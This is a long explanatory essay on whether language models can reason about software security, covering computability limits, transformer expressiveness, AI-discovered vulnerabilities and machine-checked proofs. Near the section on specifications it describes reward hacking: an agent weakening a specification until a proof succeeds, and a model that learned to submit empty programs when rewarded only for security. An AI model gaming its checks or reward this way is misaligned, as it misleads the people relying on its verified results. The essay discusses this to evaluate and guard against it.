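The proof of Rice's theorem does not depend on training, text or neural networks, so the theorem applies equally to Veracode's scanner and to a person following any method that a computer could imitate. Even if human insight is not a method of this kind, there are programs whose safety no human can currently confirm. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and run an insecure query only if it finds one. To be sure that the program is safe, a reviewer would have to know that the conjecture is true. If Rice's theorem showed that language models cannot reason about security, it would show the same about human experts.

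Developers of analysis tools accept this limit and build tools that are sometimes wrong or give no answer. A scanner that reports a flaw only when it finds a clear route from tainted input to a query will miss some flaws. If it instead reports every query it cannot prove safe, it will raise false alarms about harmless code, such as a query whose table name the program chose from a fixed list. Some tools also return "unknown" or run out of time.

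Developers can also restrict which programs people may write. A database library could refuse any query text that the program assembled while running, which would block version A along with some harmless programs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out if the compiler enforces the restriction by checking how the code is written. Developers can also require a proof that a program is safe. Software can check each step of a finished proof, even though no procedure can find a proof for every safe program.

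Restrictions and proofs work because the author of a program can choose one that is easy to check. Rice's theorem is about judging programs that someone else chose, perhaps to be as hard to check as possible. A model that writes code does not have to judge every program and can write version B instead. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think models must write insecure code.

### How models do on an undecidable problem

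Even the halting problem can be manageable for programs that people write. Sultan and colleagues tested five models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verification tools. The models had to decide whether each program stops on every input. For a program that might not stop, they also had to supply a witness, a description of an endless run that a separate tool could check.

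The scoring discourages guessing, because a correct "stops" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, the tool that won the competition. To get these scores, the researchers sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models ran outside the official competition and with different computing resources.

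The models were much worse at proving their verdicts. When they correctly answered that a program might not stop, only about 41 percent of their witnesses were valid. For an invalid witness, they lost only the point they would have earned, so their high scores mostly reflect correct verdicts. On 40 short programs, Claude's witnesses were valid 80 percent of the time, which suggests that long or complex programs caused more of the failures than the witness format did.

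Sultan and colleagues also found that renaming functions and variables did not change the results. This is some evidence against simple copying, although the programs are public and renaming leaves their structure intact. The models did well by the behavioural standard on a problem that no procedure can solve in general. Whether they meet the process standard is less clear, because a model that reaches the right verdict without a valid witness may have relied on cues.

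### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other theorems are specifically about transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, such as the 28 in Mellum 2, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer program adds tokens but no layers, so the model can do more work in parallel but still has only a fixed number of sequential steps to produce each token.

Computer scientists describe such computations as circuits of simple gates, in this case AND, OR, NOT and majority. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if these circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems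 in TC0.

The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This is fairly realistic, because the base-2 logarithm is only about 20 for an input of length one million, and real models typically use 16 or 32 bits.

TC0 includes counting and the multiplication of whole numbers, so this limit cannot explain why GPT-4 got so many 3-digit multiplications wrong. But most researchers believe that TC0 excludes the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Tracing tainted data is much the same problem, with variables as the points, assignments and function calls as the links, and a path that runs from a web form to a database query. If they are right, no fixed transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can trace data correctly through programs of every size.

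Nobody has proved that TC0 is this limited. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) still lists as an open question whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. Their theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail, so it poorly explains mistakes on a 20-line function.

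### What written steps add

A reasoning model can write down a partial result, such as "the name reaches the query function unchanged", and continue from there. The text serves as memory, so the model no longer has to do everything in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
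|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and probably not path-finding through one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise |
| Proportional to n² | Path-finding through one-way links, among other problems |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

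For a program of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million, far more steps than a model could normally write. A general construction needs that many, but tracing one value through a typical program might take far fewer. Still, Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

Their construction idealises attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Real models take a weighted mixture of information from many tokens, while the idealised version draws only on the tokens with the highest score. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also found that written steps extend what transformers can compute, even with limited precision. The limit on answering at once therefore does not apply to reasoning models. But being able to write steps does not ensure that a model will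 use them well, and reasoning models did only slightly better than the others in Veracode's tests.

### Can a transformer compute anything?

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any procedure that a computer can, given enough time and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that transformers are Turing complete. The proof assumes idealised attention and numbers of unlimited precision, and real models have neither.

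Later proofs drop some of these assumptions but add others. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses ordinary attention and rounded numbers, but lets the network slowly grow deeper and wider as the text gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that a common 16-bit number format would be enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and the number of parameters fixed, but the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, has to grow with the memory the task needs.

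*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, because it fails at simple arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. These results can all be correct because they rest on different assumptions about what stays fixed. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims of Turing completeness apply to a family of ever larger models, while users have one model with a fixed context window and precision.

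Cui and colleagues show that what such a model can compute depends largely on how the surrounding software handles text that outgrows the window. If the software simply replaces older text with a summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory and cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If the model can read and write external memory, the system can be Turing complete.

Coding agents can usually run programs, and Cui and colleagues note that a system that can run Python is Turing complete whatever model it contains. That includes an agent with a very poor model, so Turing completeness is almost no help in predicting how well an agent will review code.

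### Being able to express a procedure is not learning it

Proofs of Turing completeness show that some setting of a network's weights would carry out a given procedure, but not that training would find that setting. Pérez and colleagues made this point in 2019, and Cui and colleagues add that a model may fail to generalise a solution or to use it reliably. But if a limit such as TC0 means that no setting of the weights can solve a problem, no amount of training will help.

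Brösamle and Eckstein prove that transformers can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can, but note that training them to do so is hard. Models therefore learn less than the theorem shows they could.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search method. Models that regularly replaced their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working failed once the text became too long. Making these models larger helped, in line with the theorem, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Theorems with realistic assumptions may therefore help predict what models can learn. But these models were trained on complete examples of the right procedure, and public code rarely comes with a step-by-step security review.

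### One line of C

A small example shows what it would mean to work out a flaw rather than recognise it. This line of C comes from Blain and Noiseux, who found the pattern in code from all seven models they tested:

```
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line requests enough memory for n integers. An integer usually takes 4 bytes, so the program has to calculate 4n. If it uses 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number it can represent is 2³² − 1, and anything larger wraps around to start again from zero. For n = 2³⁰ + 1, the calculation is

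4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4

The program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes but gets 4, enough for one integer. When it stores the other 2³⁰ integers, it overwrites memory that it uses for something else, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

A model could flag the line because it has seen similar lines next to warnings about overflow. It would be right here, but it might also flag the line in a program that had already limited n to 100. Deriving the overflow condition avoids this mistake. The product wraps when 4n is at least 2³², so the line is dangerous only if n can be 2³⁰ or more. The same reasoning works for 12-byte records, where the product first wraps at n = 357,913,942, a number the model is unlikely to have seen in a tutorial.

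Familiar checks can also be wrong in a new setting. When adding two unsigned numbers, programmers can detect wrapping by testing whether the sum is smaller than one of them. This test can fail for multiplication. If n is 1,610,612,736, the program needs 6,442,450,944 bytes, but the product wraps to 2,147,483,648. That is far too little memory but still larger than n, so the test would not detect the wrap. Blain and Noiseux's tool can still look for a product smaller than n, because such a product must have wrapped and they need only one value that triggers the flaw.

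Whether the line is vulnerable at all depends on the machine. In C, "sizeof" produces a number of a type called size_t, which has 64 bits on most current desktop computers and servers. If n is an unsigned 32-bit number, the program converts it to 64 bits before multiplying. The largest possible result is

4 × (2³² − 1) = 17,179,869,180

The product stays far below 2⁶⁴, so it cannot wrap. The request for 17 gigabytes may fail, and the program should check for that, but the program will not get 4 bytes when it needs 4 billion. If n is a 64-bit number, the product can still wrap, starting at n = 2⁶².

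The "proven" flaw is therefore proven only for a machine that does this calculation in 32 bits. Blain and Noiseux report that six conventional tools missed 88 of 90 flaws that their solver had confirmed, and attribute the misses to a structural weakness in the tools. But a tool that reports no overflow for this line is correct if the count is 32-bit and the machine is 64-bit. The researchers did trigger memory errors in test programs based on several of their findings, so the danger is real. Still, to judge a particular program, a reviewer has to know n's type, its possible values and the machine the program will run on, and none of these appear in the line.

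### Which versions of "never" hold?

Rice's theorem supports the claim that no language model will ever judge the security of every program correctly. Better training cannot change this, but no other tool can judge every program correctly either. If the usual conjectures are right, the results on TC0 support the narrower claim that a fixed transformer that has to answer immediately will fail to trace data through some sufficiently large programs. Developers can get around this limit by letting the model write out steps or run an analysis tool.

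Rice's theorem does not support the skeptics' strong claim that no system trained to predict text can ever reason about security. The theorem rules out only perfection, which nobody expects of a human reviewer. None of these theorems proves the strong claim, because a proof would have to show that training on text can never produce a network that reviews ordinary programs reliably, even if such a network exists. Turing completeness does not refute the claim either, because training might never produce a network that runs the right procedure.

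## Can models find unknown flaws and prove code secure?

The theorems don't rule out a model that reviews ordinary programs well, so counterexamples could refute the skeptics' strong claim. The most promising candidates are previously unknown flaws that a model found, and proofs that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw.

Most of the tests described so far used flaws that were already public, so a model might have remembered the flaw or its fix. This can't happen with a previously unknown flaw, because no report or patch existed when developers trained the model. The type of flaw may still be familiar, though. A model that has seen thousands of memory errors could find a new one because the code resembles earlier examples, which would be interpolation.

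A tool can also find unknown flaws without understanding anything. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes, and fuzzers have found many thousands of flaws. Finding an unknown flaw rules out copying, but to rule out guesswork we have to look at what the model had to infer.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos

According to SC Media, Google introduced a flaw-hunting agent called Big Sleep in 2024. That autumn, Google announced that the agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero, but uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. One function used the column number as an array position without allowing for −1, so it could write to memory just before the array. To find the flaw, the agent had to connect a convention in one part of the program with an assumption in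 another. As a hint, Google had given it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems built to find and repair flaws in open-source projects without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and they fixed 43 of those. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, so the results don't show what the models could have done alone.

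Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's description of the model's methods. It sometimes looked at past fixes to find similar bugs that developers had missed, sometimes spotted patterns that tend to cause trouble, and sometimes understood the logic "well enough to know exactly what input would break it".

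Searching for bugs similar to a known one is close to pattern matching. In Ghostscript, a program that displays PDF and PostScript files, the model found an old change that had added a missing size check to font-handling code. It then searched for other calls to the same function and found one without the check. The model could tell from the old fix what to look for, but it still had to establish that the second call was unprotected. Shah adds in *Claude Opus 4.6 found 500 vulnerabilities* that the model built inputs to confirm its findings.

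Finding a flaw in CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, took more reasoning. CGIF reserved memory on the assumption that a compressed image is never larger than the original. This is nearly always true, but the compression method can make some data longer. A test suite could run every line of the library without exposing the flaw, because the error lies in an assumption about the method. The model had to work out that some input would break that assumption. It had probably learned about the compression method in training, but a human expert would have relied on the same knowledge.

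In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects and, in an early update, reported 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real. Only 1,094 of the real flaws were as severe as the model had estimated, so it had overrated the severity of almost a third.

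This is far better than the same kind of model does on isolated functions, where leading models often flag the patched version as well as the vulnerable one. An agent with access to the whole project can check what a function's callers do, run the program and discard false leads before reporting them.

### How many of the reports hold up?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 possible flaws. The security company VulnCheck argues in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the results fall well short of the publicity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. Between early September and early November, Anthropic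 added nearly 12,000 findings to its list but only 15 fixes.

Of the 5,083 findings that had reached a maintainer, 217, or about 4 percent, were marked as fixed. Dividing by all 37,966 findings would be misleading, because most had never reached a maintainer. Even the 4 percent figure is probably too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on Anthropic's list. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the list leaves out anything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

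A flaw can be real even if it is slow to be fixed. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reported that searching for flaws had become easy to run in parallel and that the bottleneck was now checking, prioritising and patching them. The number of fixes is therefore a better measure of how much users have benefited so far than of the model's ability to find flaws.

The share of reports that are correct is more relevant to that ability. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had examined 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent. By late August, they had confirmed 4,576 of 5,008, or 91.4 percent.

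VulnCheck questions how the rate could rise while Anthropic was withdrawing findings and marking others as duplicates. The counts do look odd, because confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 while reviewed findings rose by only 1,368. At least 65 findings reviewed earlier must have changed from unconfirmed to confirmed. There may be a good reason, such as reviewers receiving better evidence. Reviewers had examined only about a sixth of the list, and if they started with the most serious or convincing findings, the rest may contain more false alarms.

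The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed a much smaller share of the reports they received from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. That means they confirmed 24 percent of the reports they had assessed. This is a small sample from one project, and a rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug. But it suggests that the 94 percent figure depends heavily on filtering reports before they are sent.

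### Many attempts and a way to recognise success

A discovery does not reveal how many attempts found nothing. If one run of a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, then 300 independent runs have a chance of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

of finding it at least once. For someone hunting for flaws, the 297 or so wasted runs only cost money, as long as something can pick out the successes. For someone who needs to know whether a program is safe, a single run that finds nothing is almost worthless.

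When the flaw is a memory error, software can often confirm that it is real. The agent runs the program on an input it has built, while another tool checks for any access to memory outside the permitted area. If the tool reports one, the error is real, however the model came up with the input. Much of the reliability of these discoveries therefore comes from the test rather than the model's judgement.

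Other flaws don't give such a signal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. The balance lookup that shows any customer any other customer's balance is an example. It does not crash or misuse memory, so a fuzzer would not flag it. The simplest of the four methods worked best, but without an automatic test, a model or a person still has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong.

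### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some of the newest discoveries are in the mathematics that security software relies on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, but neither attack affects systems in use.

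Anthropic (2026) announced more serious flaws in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed from the start. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

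Cryptographers trust a method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, so a new weakness in a widely used one is very unlikely to have been copied from the training data. But the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timeline, and have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts the models needed or how much of the work the researchers did. The July results are less dramatic but easier to assess, because Anthropic published them.

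Finding a weakness in a cipher also differs from finding a flaw in a program, because the cipher has a short mathematical definition, whereas a code reviewer may have to follow a value through thousands of functions. The discoveries are evidence that a system trained on text can sometimes work out how to defeat a defence, but they don't show that it can review a large application.

### Why finding flaws cannot show that none are left

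Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, contrasts testing, which supports "exists" claims, with proof, which supports "forall" claims. One bad input is enough to show a flaw, but a claim of security must hold for every input. A model that has found 500 flaws in a program may have found all of them or only a tenth. For the same reason, a model's success at finding flaws is weak evidence of how safe its own code will be.

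Nobody can test every input. Even if a program accepts only files smaller than 64 megabytes, the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits. A proof can still cover them all by using a fact that stays true at every step. Suppose a program copies text into a space with room for L characters, one at a time, and i counts the characters it has copied so far. Before each copy, the program checks that i is less than L, and stops if it isn't. The proof that it never writes past the end goes like this:

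1. At the start i is 0, so i ≤ L.
2. If the program copies another character, i was less than L, so the character fits. Afterwards i is one larger, so i ≤ L is still true.
3. Therefore i ≤ L holds after any number of steps, whatever the text contains.

Programmers call a fact like i ≤ L an invariant. Finding the right invariants is often the hard part of a proof, because a real program needs many of them and they have to fit together.

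### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proving code correct took so long that few projects attempted it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library so that a fuzzer can look for crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into specifications, which state precisely what a program must and must not do. Claude then had to prove that the compiled program would meet its specification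 for every allowed input, not just those a fuzzer happened to try.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and use a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system.

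Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the typical proof size as about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so those proofs cover the repaired versions.

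Anthropic compares this with the 20 person-years for seL4. The saving in human labour is real, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. Version A of the balance lookup could still be proved safe in this sense, because it can return every customer's balance without crashing. The proofs also don't cover library code that the test programs never reach. Claude's proof about zlib, a compression library, is closer to the seL4 result. OpenNET reports that it shows the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its file format.

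Other groups have obtained similar results. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof. According to Schock (2026) in *AlphaProof Code*, human experts decided what to prove, and the work took four weeks. The verification covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

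DeepMind also put two previously fixed flaws back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. The flaws were public, so the models' training data might have included them, but that information would not have been enough to write the proofs.

RISC-V is much less common in everyday computers than x86, the processor family used in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 Linux program of a common type. The project combined leading models with guidance from human experts.

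### Why the checker need not trust the model

The result from the previous section about requesting memory makes a convenient small example. A program that needs room for n integers asks for 4n bytes, and 32-bit arithmetic gives the wrong answer if 4n reaches 2³², or 4,294,967,296. In Lean, one of the languages for machine-checked proofs, a programmer could write:

```
theorem no_wrap (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ 100) :
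    4 * n < 4294967296 := by omega
```

The claim, written before the ":=", is that if n is a whole number no larger than 100, then 4n is below the limit. The proof comes after the ":=" and here calls an automatic method for simple arithmetic. That method builds a full chain of steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

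The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a language model or a random process wrote the steps. If a model produces 99 faulty proofs and one sound one, the kernel accepts only the sound one. Models' tendency to invent plausible nonsense therefore matters much less here than in bug reports, because rejecting a faulty proof takes only computing time, while a false alarm wastes a maintainer's afternoon.

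The checker cannot verify that the theorem describes the real program. The theorem above assumes that n is at most 100. If the program never enforces that limit, it remains vulnerable even though the theorem is true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, divide the problem into two parts that no checker can verify: whether the mathematical model matches the code, and whether the specification captures what people want.

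Working from compiled code makes it easier to match the model to the program. The proof then applies to the instructions the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. Keles points out that we still have to trust a lot, including the models of the processor and of Linux. People still found bugs in seL4 after experts had scrutinised it for years and other researchers had built on it.

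### Who writes the specification?

A specification for the balance lookup might be:

for every name n, every row that the lookup returns belongs to n

Version A violates this specification because some inputs make it return everyone's rows. Version B satisfies it, and a checker could confirm that for every possible name. But version B would satisfy it even if the program didn't check whether the logged-in customer was allowed to see n's balance, and so would a function that never returns anything. The specification has to cover permissions and require a result in the right cases, and the person or model writing it has to know who is allowed to see what.

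Models can now write both proofs and specifications, but recent benchmark results that Tolmach and Klaus collect suggest that they are worse at specifications. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services, so it benefits if specifications need experts, but the figures come from other researchers. In one benchmark, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems that were almost 100 percent correct in syntax but matched the actual code only about 46 percent of the time. When the benchmark's researchers asked Claude to describe how the Etcd database keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced a description from the appendix of a well-known paper. Skeptics complain about this kind of copying, and the checker did not detect it here. The description passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd's code.

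In another study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the translations, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. A third study looked at specifications that models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code. Some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

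A specification can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers gave a translation model the false statement that 3ˣ⁺² is 51. The model's Lean version required x to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement could be proved. A similar mistake in a security proof would certify a program only for conditions that never occur.

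The danger is greater if the same model writes the specification and the proof. An agent rewarded for successful proofs could learn to weaken the specification until a proof succeeds, much as Yao and colleagues' model learned to submit empty programs when they rewarded only security.

Separating the two jobs reduces this risk. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, the specifications came from existing tests, so Claude could not make the task easier by changing the claim. But these tests only detect crashes. In the Signal project, experts chose the security properties, which gives a more useful result but requires more human work.

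Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to limit that work. People write one general rule that generates a specification for each task. For example, when an agent translates a collection of definitions from one proof language to another, the rule might require a proof that each translation is equivalent to the original. People then have to check only the rule, however many definitions there are. Theorem reports that this made the work 350 times faster than manual verification. The method suits translation because the original defines what counts as correct, whereas a new banking application has no original to compare against.

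### Is the model doing the reasoning?

The checker provides the guarantee, and a model's unsupported opinion that a library is free of memory errors would be worth far less than a proof. But the checker can't find a proof by itself, and without Claude's 180 million lines it would have had nothing to check. A skeptic could still say that the checker does the reasoning and the model only makes suggestions, but that would overlook the work of finding the proof.

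Blind guessing could not have produced them either. If a proof needed 1,000 choices with ten options each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A model that learned after each choice whether it was right would need at most 10,000 attempts, but proof checkers give only part of this feedback. They reject invalid steps, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, and only the model or a person can judge which steps are useful. For example, the invariant i ≤ L is useful because it is true and strong enough to rule out an overflow, while i ≥ 0 is also true but doesn't help.

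A model may pick useful steps because they resemble steps in other proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier essay from the verification research company Galois, reported that Claude Code could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager". The later projects needed much less help with individual proofs. If resemblance alone can guide a model through 600,000 lines about a particular program, then pattern matching in this sense can do much more than the skeptics' argument allows.

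The model and checker together meet the behavioural standard for secure reasoning about the properties they have proved, because their verdicts hold for every input within the stated limits. They also come close to the process standard, because the proof is a written argument that follows the program's behaviour step by step and that anyone can recheck. The proofs don't show whether the model alone meets either standard, because they don't record how often it was wrong before it succeeded.

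People also depend on checkers. The seL4 team used one because nobody can reliably check 200,000 lines of proof by eye, yet most people would credit the team with the reasoning. Denying a model the same credit only because it used a checker would be inconsistent. The distinction between the model and the checker matters when no checker is available. A model reviewing ordinary code usually has no formal specification to work from, so its users have to rely on its own judgement, including its false alarms.

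## What follows for people who rely on generated code?

People who use generated code have to decide how far to trust it and what to check before releasing it, but most of those decisions don't depend on whether models can reason about security. An SQL query built by joining strings is dangerous however the model came to write it, and a database library that rejects such queries will block it. Models' ability to reason matters mainly when a model's own review of the code is the last check before release.

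### Do assistants make programmers' code less secure?

Benchmarks measure what a model writes alone, but a programmer can correct its suggestions or make them worse. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared 33 people who had an AI assistant with 14 who did not. Most participants were students, and both groups could search the web. The analysis covers five short programming tasks.

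One task was to add a student's name and age to a database. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant (36 percent) wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it (7 percent). The assistant often suggested building the query by joining strings, as in version A of the balance lookup. People with the assistant also wrote fully secure answers less often when encrypting text (21 percent versus 43), signing a message (3 versus 21) and restricting access to files (12 versus 29). Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

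The abstract describes the assistant group's code as "significantly less secure", which is a stronger claim than the pooled result supports. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 14 people in the comparison group, one or two different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably.

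On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the file task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among people with secure answers, although the secure group had only about four people. Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew more about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written better code.

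The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022 that often answered in JavaScript when people wanted C. Studies with newer models have not found the same harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build the login and link-saving functions of a small web application. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. The researchers gave each working program a point for each of five security requirements it met. Scores averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

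These differences were not statistically significant, but they run in the opposite direction from the 2022 results. The share of programs that stored passwords insecurely was 40 percent without AI and 19 percent with it, and the share vulnerable to SQL injection fell from 21 to about 11 percent. There is a familiar way to avoid each of these flaws. About 95 percent of the programs were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery with or without AI. In this attack, another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend.

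Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot (running GPT-4o) and one without. The harder task required a program that could read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system that grants limited access without sharing a password. Twenty of the 22 developers with Copilot finished a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without.

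No program in either group was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. The harder task could show little difference, because every program the researchers analysed lacked the same three OAuth protections. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. After each task, the developers rated whether they had solved it securely. Only 11 of the 88 ratings acknowledged a problem, three for work with Copilot and eight for work without it, so programmers can be overconfident without an assistant too.

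Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, blame inconsistent methods for many of the conflicting findings in this field. In one comparison they describe, a single person wrote all the human code. In another, the models worked from descriptions extracted from finished human programs, so their task differed from the humans'. The three user studies above also differ in their participants, tasks and models. These studies suggest that assistants no longer clearly make programmers' code worse, but they don't show that using one makes it safe.

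### Is a second model an independent reviewer?

Some teams have one model write code and another review it. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer misses the same flaws that the writer tends to introduce. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from earlier work on software reliability:

share of tasks with an undetected flaw = (flaw rate × miss rate) + covariance

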